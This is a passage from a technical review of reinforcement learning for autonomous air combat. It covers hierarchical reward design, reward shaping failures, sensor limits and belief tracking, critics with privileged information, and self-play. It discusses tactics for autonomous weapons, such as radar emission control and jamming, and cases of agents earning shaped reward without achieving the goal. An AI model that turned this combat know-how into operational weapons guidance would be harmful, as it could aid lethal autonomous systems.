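*T* = exp(−(*t*/10°)⁴)

*B* = exp(−(*b*/25°)²)

*D* = 1 within 3.5 km, and exp(−((*d* − 3.5)/10)²) beyond that, with the distance *d* in kilometres.

The angles *a* and *t* are both zero when the agent sits directly behind the enemy and points at it, and *b* is the agent's own bank angle. At each step the low-level policies receive

engage: 0.05 × √(*A* × *T* × *B* × *D*)

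attack: 0.05 × √(*A* × *B* × *D*), plus 4.5 cos *t* + 5.5 for a kill

defend: (new distance − old distance) / map size.

All three also lose 0.1 for each shot and 5 for crashing, leaving the map or being shot down. The attack policy earns 10 for a kill from directly behind and 1 for a kill from the front. The commander receives only a kill reward, rescaled to between 1 and 5, and the penalty of 5 for a loss, so its net reward for trading one aircraft for one enemy is at most 0.

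The engage factors are multiplied together, so one low factor makes the whole reward low. If *t* is 20 degrees, *T* is about one ten-millionth. An aircraft in a perfect position but banked at 75 degrees, as in a hard turn, earns about 1% of the full reward. The agent therefore gets most of its feedback at the end of a successful pursuit, which an untrained agent rarely reaches against a good opponent.

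Selmonaj and colleagues deal with this by training in stages. The agent first fights an opponent that flies to random points, then one that flies at the agent and fires by a fixed rule, then itself, and finally a mixture of earlier policies. The commander begins to learn only after the low-level policies have completed all four stages.

The table shows the results of 1,000 fights in each condition. SPO and PPO are two similar training algorithms, and the single-level policy flies each aircraft directly, without a commander.

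| Team size | Policy | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | Hierarchy, SPO | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| | Hierarchy, PPO | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| | Single-level | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| 5 against 5 | Hierarchy, SPO | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| | Hierarchy, PPO | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| | Single-level | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 against 10 | Hierarchy, SPO | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| | Hierarchy, PPO | 80% | 7% | 13% |
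| | Single-level | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The gap of 83% against 0% may not be due to hierarchy alone, because the single-level policy lacked more than a commander. It also had no pre-trained skills, skipped the staged training, met strong opponents from the start and used a plainer network. Selmonaj and colleagues state that they chose this comparison instead of removing one component at a time. The result shows that the full system works and that a policy without any of these components fails, but not how much of the gap the commander accounts for. Testing teams that used only the fully trained attack policy would have been more informative.

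*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, suggests that staged training matters a great deal by itself. The study used a simpler simulator in which aircraft stay at a constant altitude. There too, a standard single-level policy without staged training did worse than the hierarchy. That policy also scored worse in training than the study's fight policy had halfway through its stages. The fight policy flies an aircraft directly, without a commander, so hierarchy cannot explain the second difference.

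*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing hierarchy and pre-training separately on long robot-arm manipulation tasks. With pre-training, a single-level policy improved but still performed worse than the hierarchical one. The hierarchical policy did much worse without large-scale pre-training. Both hierarchy and pre-training may matter in air combat too.

The Swiss results contain one good piece of evidence for the commander. The opposing aircraft switched at random among the same low-level policies, using attack 70% of the time, engage 20% and defend 10%. In the ten-against-ten fights, the SPO-trained commander chose them 72%, 21% and 7% of the time. Since the proportions were nearly the same but the commander's side won 83% of the fights, its advantage must have come from when it chose each policy.

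### What fixed skills rule out

A selector can only choose among the behaviours its low-level policies have already learned. None of PHANG-MAN's policies had much incentive to fire inside 800 feet, so the selector could not have carried through a head-on attack even if its own reward had favoured one. Because the low-level policies' weights were frozen, the selector's reward could not train them to do so.

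The Swiss system has similar gaps. Its engage and defend policies get no reward for a kill and a penalty of 0.1 for every shot, so never firing maximizes their reward. If an enemy passes in front of a defending aircraft, the aircraft won't fire until the commander switches it to the attack policy. The low-level policies were also trained in one-against-one fights and observe only the nearest enemy, so the commander, which observes two, cannot order an attack on the farther one.

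That restriction may reduce performance. In the constant-altitude study, Selmonaj and colleagues compared commanders that could choose a target with commanders that could only choose between fighting and fleeing. Letting the commander choose a target raised the best design's win rate from 54% to 64%. But when the commander observed three enemies instead of two and could pick any of them, its win rate fell to 48%.

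Leaving part of a decision to ordinary code also limits what the policy can learn. In Sun and Tan's simulator, such code picks the weapon, so the policy cannot learn to save a particular missile for a later target.

Pope and colleagues count it as an advantage of their design that designers can add a new low-level policy to fill a gap they have noticed, though this is less useful for gaps nobody has noticed. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed low-level controllers may adapt poorly to new or fast-changing situations. Training both levels together would let the controllers keep adapting, but the high-level policy would then have to learn while the skills it relies on were changing, which freezing was meant to avoid.

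### How shaped rewards go wrong

An agent learns to collect the reward its designers wrote, which may differ from the result they wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Some involved a reward that captured the goal imperfectly, and others a simulation that lacked a constraint the developers had taken for granted. Air combat studies report less spectacular cases, but these clearly show how an agent can earn reward without achieving the intended result.

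The best-documented case is the escape policy in the constant-altitude study. Its basic reward had only penalties: 2 for being shot down, 2 for hitting a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the area. To encourage the aircraft to keep away from the enemy, Selmonaj and colleagues tried adding a bonus of 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 km away and a matching penalty for every step within 6 km. In another version, the aircraft also had to fly faster than 600 knots to earn the bonus. Both versions survived for slightly less time in training than the policy with penalties alone, and both lost more often in testing. The version with the speed condition did worst because its aircraft flew out of the area more often.

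The sizes of the rewards help to explain this. Twenty steps at a safe distance earned a large enough bonus to cancel the penalty for being shot down, and 50 steps cancelled the penalty for leaving the area. A training fight could last 300 steps, so the bonus could reach 30. An aircraft that stayed alive would still have earned more than one that did not, but the penalties were a small part of the total.

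One form of shaping avoids this problem. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that designers can add

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ without changing which policy is best. Here Φ, the potential, is any function that scores how promising a state is. Over a fight of *n* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀),

because every term in between cancels. If the designers set Φ to zero at the end of a fight, the total depends only on the starting state, and no way of flying can increase it. The agent gets earlier feedback but cannot profit from collecting bonuses for their own sake.

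The defend policy in the later Swiss system comes close to this form. Its reward is the change in distance divided by the size of the map, so an aircraft that flies away and returns gains no net reward. Without discounting, the distance rewards for a whole fight add up to roughly 1 at most, while the penalty for being shot down is 5. The formula omits the discount factor γ, so the exact guarantee does not apply. PHANG-MAN's control-zone reward is further from this form because it gives up to 1 at every step for a good position, and a kill ends these rewards.

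A reward formula can also encourage the opposite of what its designers intended. In the constant-altitude study, the fight policy's reward for a kill includes a bonus meant to encourage efficient use of ammunition. As published, the bonus is the share of ammunition already used, so it increases with the amount used. This may be a misprint, but training with the published formula would favor wasteful kills.

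Sharing rewards within a team also had side effects. When each aircraft received half of its teammates' rewards in addition to its own, the more agile type, which carried rockets, earned more in training and the other type earned less. Of the three reward designs that Selmonaj and colleagues compared, this one produced the worst results in testing. They suspect that it encouraged "lazy agents", which benefit from their teammates' work. Liu and colleagues, however, successfully combined shared and individual rewards in missile combat.

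A shaping term that helps one design may not help another. The commander in the constant-altitude study received a small bonus for ordering an attack from a good firing position or an escape from a bad one. The bonus raised the win rate from 56% to 64% when the commander made a separate decision for each aircraft. When it made a single decision for the whole team, the win rate was 61% without the bonus and 59% with it.

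Careful reward shaping cannot correct a main reward that omits something important. In the constant-altitude study, an aircraft that shot down a teammate lost 2 points. Selmonaj and colleagues tried taking 2 points from the victim as well. Friendly fire became less frequent, but more fights ended in a draw, and they concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance. Their conclusion follows from their definition of a win, which is destroying every enemy aircraft, regardless of how many friendly ones survive. They kept the original penalty for the low-level policies and left friendly fire out of the commander's reward.

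## Acting on imperfect information

PHANG-MAN and most of the other agents described so far receive their opponent's exact position at every step. A real aircraft first has to find its opponent with sensors that cover only part of the sky and make errors. This makes the problem harder, because two situations that require opposite actions can produce the same observation.

### The partially observable game

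Pierron and Lahire define the problem by eight components:

⟨*N*, *S*, {*A*ᵢ}, *P*, {*Ω*ᵢ}, *O*, {*R*ᵢ}, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | Example in a missile fight |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | the agents | all the aircraft that learned policies fly |
| *S* | the possible states | every combination of positions, speeds, fuel and missiles in flight |
| *A*ᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | turn, climb, accelerate, launch |
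| *P* | the probability of each next state, given the present state and all agents' actions | the flight and missile models |
| *Ω*ᵢ | the observations agent *i* can receive | radar readings, warnings, a partner's messages |
| *O* | the rule that produces observations from the state | the sensor models, with their blind spots and errors |
| *R*ᵢ | agent *i*'s reward | points for a kill, a penalty for a loss |
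| γ | the discount factor | 0.99 |

This model adds observations and the rule *O* to the ordinary Markov decision process. If *O* gave every agent the whole state, the two would differ only in the number of agents. Pierron and Lahire call the general case a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. When the agents' rewards conflict, as they do between two sides in a fight, the more exact name is a partially observable stochastic game.

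In a game with imperfect information, the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed and done, not just its latest observation. This history grows with every step, so the agent needs a summary of it.

### Beliefs about a lost opponent

The standard summary is the belief state, which *SkyNet* (2026), a paper on planning in games with hidden information, describes as the distribution over hidden states. It assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, the agent updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

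*b*′(*s*′) ∝ Pr(*o* | *s*′) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum on the right predicts where things have moved since the last update. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely.

Suppose that an opponent flying at 300 metres a second disappears from radar. After 20 seconds it may be anywhere within

300 × 20 = 6,000 metres

of its last known position. Ignoring altitude, that is a circle of 113 square kilometres. After a minute the radius is 18 kilometres and the area is nine times as large.

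The agent can narrow down the opponent's possible positions if it remembers the opponent's last heading. Only an aircraft that flew straight on can be the full 6 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, an aircraft in a steady 5 g turn flies a circle with a radius of about 1.9 kilometres and needs almost 20 seconds to reverse course. It would then be about 3.7 kilometres to one side of where it disappeared, heading back the way it came. If 5 g is the limit, the agent can rule out nearly everything behind the last known position. However, it still can't tell whether the opponent is flying away or has turned round to attack.

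Failing to find the opponent is also informative. Say the radar now covers a region that holds 25% of the probability, and would detect an aircraft there nine times out of ten. If the scan finds nothing, the probability for that region falls to

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75) = 3%

and the rest of the map gains what it lost. An agent without a memory would search the same empty region again.

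In a game, the transition function *P* also depends on the opponent's actions, so the agent cannot predict the opponent's movement without making assumptions about its policy. An agent that expects an opponent to fly straight on after losing track of it will search mostly ahead of it, and an opponent that has learned this will turn. A good agent would also estimate what the opponent knows about it, because an opponent flies differently once it has detected the agent.

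Small drones have used explicit beliefs in real flights. *Developing Modular Autonomous Capabilities for sUAS Operations* (2022) describes a drone that searched for another using a ground radar and a camera. Its map had 20-metre cells and reached 400 metres in each direction and 200 metres up, for a total of about 16,000 cells. A box 12 kilometres wide and 6 kilometres high would need 108 million cells of that size, and they would hold only positions, not speeds or headings. A particle filter needs less computation. It keeps a few thousand guesses, moves each one forward, and drops those that conflict with new observations. According to *SkyNet*, explicit belief methods greatly improve play in games such as poker but add a lot of computation, and using a neural network's memory as an implicit belief requires less.

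### What the sensors leave out

A fighter's radar covers a cone in front of the aircraft. In a 2023 design by Kong and colleagues, which Pierron and Lahire describe, the radar reaches 20 nautical miles within a restricted cone. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 300 metres a second each close that distance in about a minute. Readings inside the cone also contain errors. An error of one degree in angle misplaces an aircraft by 17 metres at one kilometre and by 700 metres at 40 kilometres.

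A radar warning receiver detects pulses from other radars and can estimate their direction. It can't determine range from signal strength alone, because a radar with four times the power produces an equally strong signal from twice the distance. The pilot can estimate the range of a stationary radar by flying sideways and measuring how its direction changes. After two kilometres, the direction to a radar 20 kilometres away has shifted by 5.7 degrees, and to one 40 kilometres away by 2.9 degrees. If the radar is on a moving aircraft, many combinations of distance and course fit the same shift.

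Infrared sensors have a similar weakness, but they emit nothing an enemy could detect. AI agents have already used data from an infrared search-and-track pod to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights of the X-62, a modified F-16 (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

Li and colleagues' agent receives the distance, bearing and approach speed of the nearest incoming missile. A real pilot usually lacks this information because missiles are too small for the aircraft's radar to detect at long range. *BVR Gym* (2024), an open simulator, does not give it to its agent. The agent observes a flash from an aircraft it was tracking, treats the flash as a missile launch, and has to evade a missile it cannot locate. Its reward is the smallest distance between itself and the missile, which is zero if the missile hits.

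An aircraft that knows when and where a missile was launched may still not know when it will hit. In a test case by Sun and Tan, a missile fired from 30 kilometres at an F-16 in straight flight hit after 36 seconds with simple guidance and after 28 seconds with a more elaborate method, so a target that doesn't know the guidance method faces eight seconds of uncertainty about the time of impact. Evading several missiles is harder still. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (2024) points out that the best manoeuvre against one missile can differ from the best against another, and an aircraft can fly only one of them.

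An opponent that turns away may be leaving, evading a missile it believes is coming, or drawing its pursuer towards a second aircraft, and its radar track looks the same in all three cases. Identity can also be uncertain, and misidentifying an aircraft can start or widen a conflict. Published simulators tend to remove the uncertainty about identity. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the data on each aircraft include its team, so a policy trained there does not have to identify which contacts are hostile.

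A jammer transmits on the radar's frequency to drown out the echo. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal travels both ways, while the jamming travels one way and weakens with the square. Halving the distance makes the echo 16 times as strong and the jamming four times as strong, so jamming is most effective at long range and the radar can detect the echo again at short range. Other jammers transmit false echoes. Averaging many readings reduces random noise but does not remove a false echo that moves like a real aircraft.

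**Communication.** Teammates can tell each other about aircraft the others cannot see, if their messages arrive. Pierron and Lahire found that many studies assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within a team, although real links suffer interference and crews sometimes keep silent on purpose. Kong and colleagues limit communication to 6,000 feet. Two aircraft flying directly away from each other, each at 300 metres a second, would leave that range in about three seconds. Late messages are also less accurate, because an enemy may move 1.5 kilometres in five seconds.

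### Why distance makes information decisive

In a dogfight, each pilot usually knows where the other aircraft is, and they compete over angles and speed. Beyond visual range, an aircraft can lose to an opponent it never detected.

In an invented example, two aircraft approach each other at a combined 600 metres a second. One can detect the other at 60 kilometres but can itself be detected only at 40, so it has 33 seconds to act before its opponent can detect it. That is about as long as the missile in Sun and Tan's test case took to reach its target, and the opponent cannot recover the lost time by turning skilfully.

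Searching with radar can also reveal an aircraft to its opponent. The opponent's warning receiver can often detect the radar from farther away than the radar can detect the opponent, because the pulse only has to reach the receiver but must travel back to the radar to be useful. The policy in Sun and Tan's simulator has no command for the radar, so it cannot learn when to keep the radar off.

Mistakes also take longer to show and are harder to correct. A dogfighting agent that misjudges an angle gets a new observation 20 milliseconds later. An agent that launches at a false or outdated track has used up a missile and may not detect the error for half a minute. During that time, it may have to keep its radar on the target to guide the missile, which limits where it can fly.

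### How many studies gave the agent the answer

Pierron and Lahire compare 22 studies from 2019 to 2025. One is about navigation without an opponent. The other 21 divide as follows:

| How the study treats detection | Within visual range | Beyond visual range |
|---|---|---|
| No radar model | 7 | 3 |
| Radar for lock-on and guidance only, opponent always visible | 0 | 3 |
| Some form of radar detection or partial observation | 4 | 4 |

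In 13 of the 21 combat studies, the agent did not have to detect its opponent by radar. This is a reasonable simplification for a dogfight in clear weather, but a larger omission in the six long-range studies, because finding the enemy is a central part of that fight. Leaving out detection has become less common, falling from seven of the eight combat studies up to 2022 to six of the 13 since.

The categories are coarse. BVR Gym counts as having no radar model, yet it hides missiles after launch. Selmonaj and colleagues' early system is in the same row, although its agents receive data on only some of the enemies. Studies in the last row may still model radar simply. B-ACE, for example, gives full information inside a radar cone and none outside it, and does not let teammates share data on enemies. More exact models are difficult to build in open research because the performance of military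 sensors is secret.

### Giving the policy a memory

The simplest memory is a stack of recent observations. Instead of the current observation alone, the policy receives the last *n*:

(*o*ₜ, *o*ₜ₋₁, …, *o*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁)

Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, measured how much this helps. The simulator was very simple, so their result is now of historical interest, but few later experiments vary noise and memory so systematically. Two aircraft flew in two dimensions at 4 to 8 metres a second, closer to the speed of model aircraft than of fighters. The agent chose among nine combinations of turning and changing speed. It received seven numbers as input, and the simulator added random errors to the enemy's position and a small error to its heading. At each step the agent gained up to 1 point for aiming at the enemy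 from behind and lost up to 1 when the enemy did the same to it. The table shows the highest score for each combination of noise and memory.

| Position noise | 1 observation | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.3 | 105.1 | 106.9 | 104.6 |
| 3 | 102.8 | 102.1 | 101.6 | 102.8 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| 40 | 19.1 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |

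Stacking made little difference when the noise was low. At the highest noise level, it more than doubled the score, from 19.1 to 45.5, but that was still less than half of what the agent scored with almost exact data.

Tasbas and colleagues describe the noise figure of 40 sometimes as a variance and sometimes as a standard deviation, so the size of these errors is unclear. The typical error along each axis is about 6 metres if 40 is a variance, and 40 metres if it is a standard deviation. An error of 40 metres would be large, because the agent scores only within 100 metres.

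Whether the noise figures are variances or standard deviations, the network made poor use of its memory. The agent received the enemy's exact speed and nearly exact heading, so it had enough information to shift old positions forward and average them. Averaging eight independent readings divides the variance by eight. If the figures are variances, this would reduce noise of 40 to 5, at which an agent with one observation scored 90.8. If they are standard deviations, it would reduce the noise to about 14, and the score should be somewhere between 44 and 68. The trained agent scored 45.5.

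The training opponent also mattered under noise. In 1,000 fights at noise level 10, an agent that had trained against copies of itself won 726 and lost 99 against one that had not.

A stack also has a fixed length. Eight observations taken 0.4 seconds apart span less than three seconds, and remembering an opponent lost for 20 seconds would take about 50. A recurrent network avoids this limit by carrying a set of numbers, the hidden state *h*, from one step to the next:

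*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

The policy then chooses its action from *h*ₜ. Training adjusts *f*, so the network learns what to keep. In the common LSTM (long short-term memory) design, learned gates control how much of the old memory to erase and how much of the new observation to store.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Air-to-Air Combat Maneuver Generation in a Realistic Environment*, Bae, Jung and colleagues (2023) used this design for gunfights. The agent set the control surfaces of a detailed flight model and received data from a forward-facing radar whose errors grew in proportion to distance. Simplified rules for eyesight let it detect an opponent outside the radar cone. Bae and colleagues trained the agent with soft actor-critic on a curriculum that restricted which situations it explored. They concluded that the combination could deal with sensor limits and errors in a noisy environment.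 The study is an early example of combining a full flight model with imperfect sensors, but it covers one-against-one gunfights, where an opponent rarely stays out of sight for long.

Later work often combines methods. *Decision making and confrontation in close range air combat* uses both LSTM layers and stacked past inputs in a detailed F-16 model, and reports a win rate above 90% against classical single-agent methods. It also uses expert strategies, a curriculum and curiosity rewards, so the win rate does not measure the effect of memory alone.

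Attention is a third way to use the past. The network keeps many earlier observations and weights each one by its relevance to the present. A launch flash from 25 seconds ago can then count for more than anything in the last five seconds, whereas a recurrent network would have to carry it through every step in between. *An improved PPO GTrXL algorithm for missile evasion* combines PPO with an attention-based memory and reports that the win rate rose from 63.3% to at least 80%. Attention requires more computation as the number of stored observations grows.

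All these networks learn to remember only what increased their reward in training. If no training opponent ever disappeared for 20 seconds and came back from behind, the agent was never rewarded for keeping track of an opponent that does this. A network may also store what it observed without any indication of how reliable it still is. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) tries to fix this by giving the policy both an estimate, μ, and a measure of its uncertainty, Σ. The idea is sensible, but the gain so far is small. In a small pilot experiment outside air combat, the policy nearly matched the best ordinary recurrent network overall and did slightly better under the heaviest noise.

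### Tracking filters

Engineers solved part of this problem long before deep learning. A tracking filter, such as the Kalman filter, estimates a target's position and velocity, along with the likely size of the error. It predicts the next position, then corrects it with the next radar reading, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

For example, if the prediction has a typical error of 300 metres and the radar reading one of 100 metres, the weight of the reading is

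300² / (300² + 100²) = 0.9

and the combined estimate has a typical error of 95 metres. When readings stop, the filter keeps predicting and its stated error grows, which is the kind of information a policy needs to decide whether to search or shoot.

The filter's accuracy depends on its model of how targets move. If it assumes straight flight and the opponent enters a 5 g turn at 300 metres a second, its predicted position is off by about 600 metres after five seconds without a reading. A filter that allows for sharp turns makes smaller errors when the opponent turns but smooths out less noise in straight flight. When two aircraft cross, the filter may also assign a reading to the wrong one. It estimates only where an aircraft is, so the policy still has to predict what the aircraft will do.

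A designer can combine the two methods by giving a learned policy the filter's estimate and its error. This seems a better starting point than expecting a network to learn to average observations by itself, since Tasbas and colleagues' network gained little from its eight observations.

### A critic that knows more than the policy

Centralised training with decentralised execution helps with hidden information as well as teamwork, because the simulator can give the critic information that the policy cannot observe. The method also works for a single aircraft, where researchers call it asymmetric actor-critic.

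Suppose an agent flies straight and a hidden opponent shoots it down. A critic limited to the agent's observations cannot predict the loss and may attribute it to the agent's last action. A critic that receives the opponent's position could predict the loss several seconds before it happens, so its feedback on each action is less noisy.

A critic that receives only the true state can still mislead the policy. For example, if an enemy is ten kilometres behind the agent, the agent will probably turn to face it if it watched the enemy go there, but will fly on if it never detected the enemy. The state is the same in both cases, but the expected returns differ because the agent's knowledge differs, and a critic given only the state averages them. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) recounts that researchers proved early versions of the method to be biased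 for this sort of reason, and that Baisero and Amato removed the bias in 2022 by giving the critic the agent's history as well as the state.

A policy trained to copy an expert that has full information never learns to search for the enemy, because the expert always knows where the enemy is and never has to look. This flaw is worse, although the approach seems simpler.

The critic does not need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that any extra signal that depends on the state keeps the training updates unbiased. In the paper's experiments, carefully chosen signals matched or beat full access to the state. For air combat, one might give the critic the position of an unseen missile but not the fuel level of a distant aircraft.

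A better critic teaches the agent to act well on its observations, but it gives the policy no extra information during the fight. If those observations are the same whether the sky behind the agent is empty or holds an enemy, the agent has to use one action for both cases or turn to look.

### BVR Sim

Sun and Tan's BVR Sim, released in August 2026, is an open simulator that combines many of these elements. It supports several types of fighter and uses radar characteristics specific to each type where they are available. Each aircraft records the enemies it has detected, its partners, its radar locks and the missiles that threaten it. A command to fire has an effect only if there is a suitable tracked target.

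The observation is a table with one row of 40 numbers for each aircraft and missile. The numbers cover motion, orientation, team, threat and weapons, and include a flag for whether the row is valid. Rows for absent objects contain zeros. Sun and Tan do not specify whether an enemy outside radar coverage counts as absent, which determines how much of the problem the policy has left to solve.

For centralised training, one of the simulator's interfaces combines the observations of all the agents and passes them to the critic. The critic still does not receive the full state, because the combined observations leave out any enemy that no teammate has detected.

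Sun and Tan trained teams of two aircraft with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, and the average reward rose with both. They ran each algorithm once and describe the result as a check that the software works. They say it is not evidence that the aircraft learned to coordinate.

Their larger experiment, in which the policy trained on the F-16 also flew the F-22, concerns a different kind of imperfect knowledge, about how the agent's own aircraft will respond. Across the four unfamiliar types of aircraft, that policy won 45.5% of its fights with a controller tuned for each type and 13.2% with the F-16's settings. A policy trained on all five types won 55.3% of its fights across them, compared with 47.0% for the F-16 policy. It also did better in the F-16 itself, winning 65.9% of its fights compared with the F-16 policy's 52.8%.

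Sun and Tan state that BVR Sim uses simplified radar and missile models and does not fully model electronic warfare, communications, weather or terrain masking. A policy could therefore do well in BVR Sim even if none of its simulated fights included a jammed radar or a broken data link.

### What DARPA's AIR programme is for

In November 2022, the US military's research agency DARPA started a programme on these problems called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). Its call for proposals, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022), asked for agents for "live, multi-ship, beyond visual range" missions, offensive and defensive. AIR follows Air Combat Evolution, which dealt with dogfights.

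According to DARPA's *AIR* programme page, earlier research avoided fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, and models that allow for uncertain knowledge of both the adversary and oneself, including deception. The work has two parts: building fast, accurate models that represent their own uncertainty and improve as data come in, and developing algorithms that let several aircraft make tactical decisions in real time without a central controller.

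The first part addresses a recurring conflict in this research. Training needs millions of fights, which favours simple sensor models, but a policy trained on them may learn tactics that work only because the sensors are simple. With a fast model that also estimates its own error, the agent could train across the whole range of plausible sensors, which flight data could then narrow. Contractors have been working on this for some time. BAE Systems' *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* (2024) announced a $4 million contract for the first phase.

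Acting on imperfect information remains an open problem. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights between AI-enabled systems as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 modified under the VENOM project. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said at the time that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the "fog and friction" of war. Those flights used one aircraft at a time. Tests with several aircraft are to follow over the next 12 to 24 months, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*.

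## Training against copies and past versions of the agent

Even an agent with perfect sensors can lose to an opponent unlike any it has trained against, because it learns only from its training fights. The simplest opponent to build is a program that follows fixed rules. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator for the AlphaDogfight Trials, wrote several. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes one type that can brake sharply when a pursuer closes in from behind, so that the pursuer overshoots. An agent that trains only against such a program may learn to slow down early in every pursuit. This habit does no harm in training, but it will let an opponent that accelerates instead get away.

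A high win rate can result from overfitting. Li and colleagues trained one version of their missile-combat agent only against opponents of fixed difficulty, and they attribute its high win rate mainly to overfitting to a single strategy.

Self-play replaces the fixed program with a copy of the agent, so the opponent improves as the agent does. In their simple two-dimensional simulator, Tasbas and colleagues updated the copy every 50,000 steps. They also tried making the copy act at random part of the time. With no random actions, the agent won 726 of 1,000 fights against an agent trained without self-play. Its wins rose slightly, to 753 and 758, when the copy acted at random 20% and 50% of the time, but fell to 574 at 90%. Some randomness did no harm, perhaps because it led the agent into situations that an exact copy would have avoided. All four agents faced the same test opponent, so the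 results are weak evidence of how they would do against others.

### When both sides learn

From the agent's point of view, the opponent is part of the environment. If *b* is the opponent's action and ν is its policy, the probability of the next state is

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ over *b* of ν(*b* | *s*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*).

The last factor, the simulator's physics, stays the same. But whenever the opponent learns, ν changes, and so does the left-hand side. An action that used to win may now lose, and the critic's predictions go out of date. This non-stationarity also affects teammates that learn together, but an opponent changes in whatever way hurts the agent most.

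Training on old data can also hurt the agent's performance. Selmonaj and colleagues found that soft actor-critic, which reuses stored flights, did worse than two methods that use only recent ones. They suggest the cause was stored flights against obsolete opponents. That is a risk in self-play, but it does not explain their result well, because they made the comparison at the first level of training, where the opponent does not learn.

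Designers can keep the learning problem from changing for a while by freezing one side as the other learns, then swapping roles. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the well-known drawback that the agent overfits to the single frozen opponent and forgets how to beat the opponent's past versions.

### The Coliseum and the four training levels

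APL's training system, the Coliseum, deals with forgetting by keeping a store of past agents. As DeMay and colleagues describe it, training repeats three steps:

1. The newest agent fights opponents drawn from the store, with skilled ones more likely to come up.
2. The system periodically calculates the agent's win ratio.
3. When the ratio reaches a set level, the system copies the agent into the store and continues training it as the next version.

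Each promotion can also move the training scenario one step closer to the full fight, which may make shaped rewards unnecessary. The Coliseum estimates skill with Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. In its common form, an agent with rating *R*₁ has an expected score against one with rating *R*₂ of

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a score of 76%.

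Selmonaj and colleagues introduce past versions only in the last of their four training levels. Level 3 is self-play, and level 4 is league play, where the agent faces a randomly chosen low-level policy from level 3 in each fight. Each level starts with the policy the previous one produced.

The attack policy from level 4 was tested in one-against-one fights with its level 3 predecessor to measure what the league added. The F-16 version won 64% of the fights and lost 15%, and the version for the slower A-4 won 56% and lost 19%. The rest were draws. These results correspond to Elo leads of about 186 and 135 points.

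The league may not account for all of the improvement. The level 4 policy had up to 30 more hours of training than its predecessor, and had already practised against it. The league also had less variety than its size suggests, because only the two attack policies among its six had any incentive to shoot. A fairer test would give the level 3 policy the same extra hours of self-play and then have both policies fight an opponent that neither had met.

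### Three tactics in a circle

Self-play assumes that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains. Games where this holds are called transitive.

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on and each pilot chooses one of three tactics. A pilot who charges keeps firing until the aircraft pass each other. A pilot who sidesteps leaves the line of fire early and turns in behind a charging aircraft. A pilot who hangs back slows down and waits, and can then catch a sidestepping aircraft while it is turning, but is an easy target for a charge. The table shows how often the tactic in each row wins.

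| | Against charge | Against sidestep | Against hang back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Sidestep | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Hang back | 20% | 80% | 50% |

An agent that starts by charging and trains against its latest copy will learn to sidestep, then to hang back, and then to charge again. Each version beats the one before it in 80% of fights, so it would pass a 70% promotion threshold every time, even though the agent returns to its original strategy after three promotions.

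Elo ratings cannot show that the three versions beat each other in a circle. If all three fight each other equally often, each wins half its fights and they all get the same rating, which predicts an even fight between any two of them. The error is worse if each version fights only its predecessor. An 80% win rate is then worth 241 points, so the second charging agent, which comes three versions after the first, is rated 722 points higher. The ratings predict that it would beat the first in 98% of fights, although the two fly identically. A table of every version's results against every other would show the circle.

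Real games usually combine both patterns. Better aim helps against any opponent, but how well a tactic works depends on what the opponent does. *Open-ended Learning* notes that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, and air combat has both. Cycles probably matter more at long range, where a pilot who cannot see the enemy may have to commit to a tactic without knowing the enemy's.

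No single tactic in the example is safe, because each loses 80% of its fights to the right reply. An agent that picks each with a probability of one third wins

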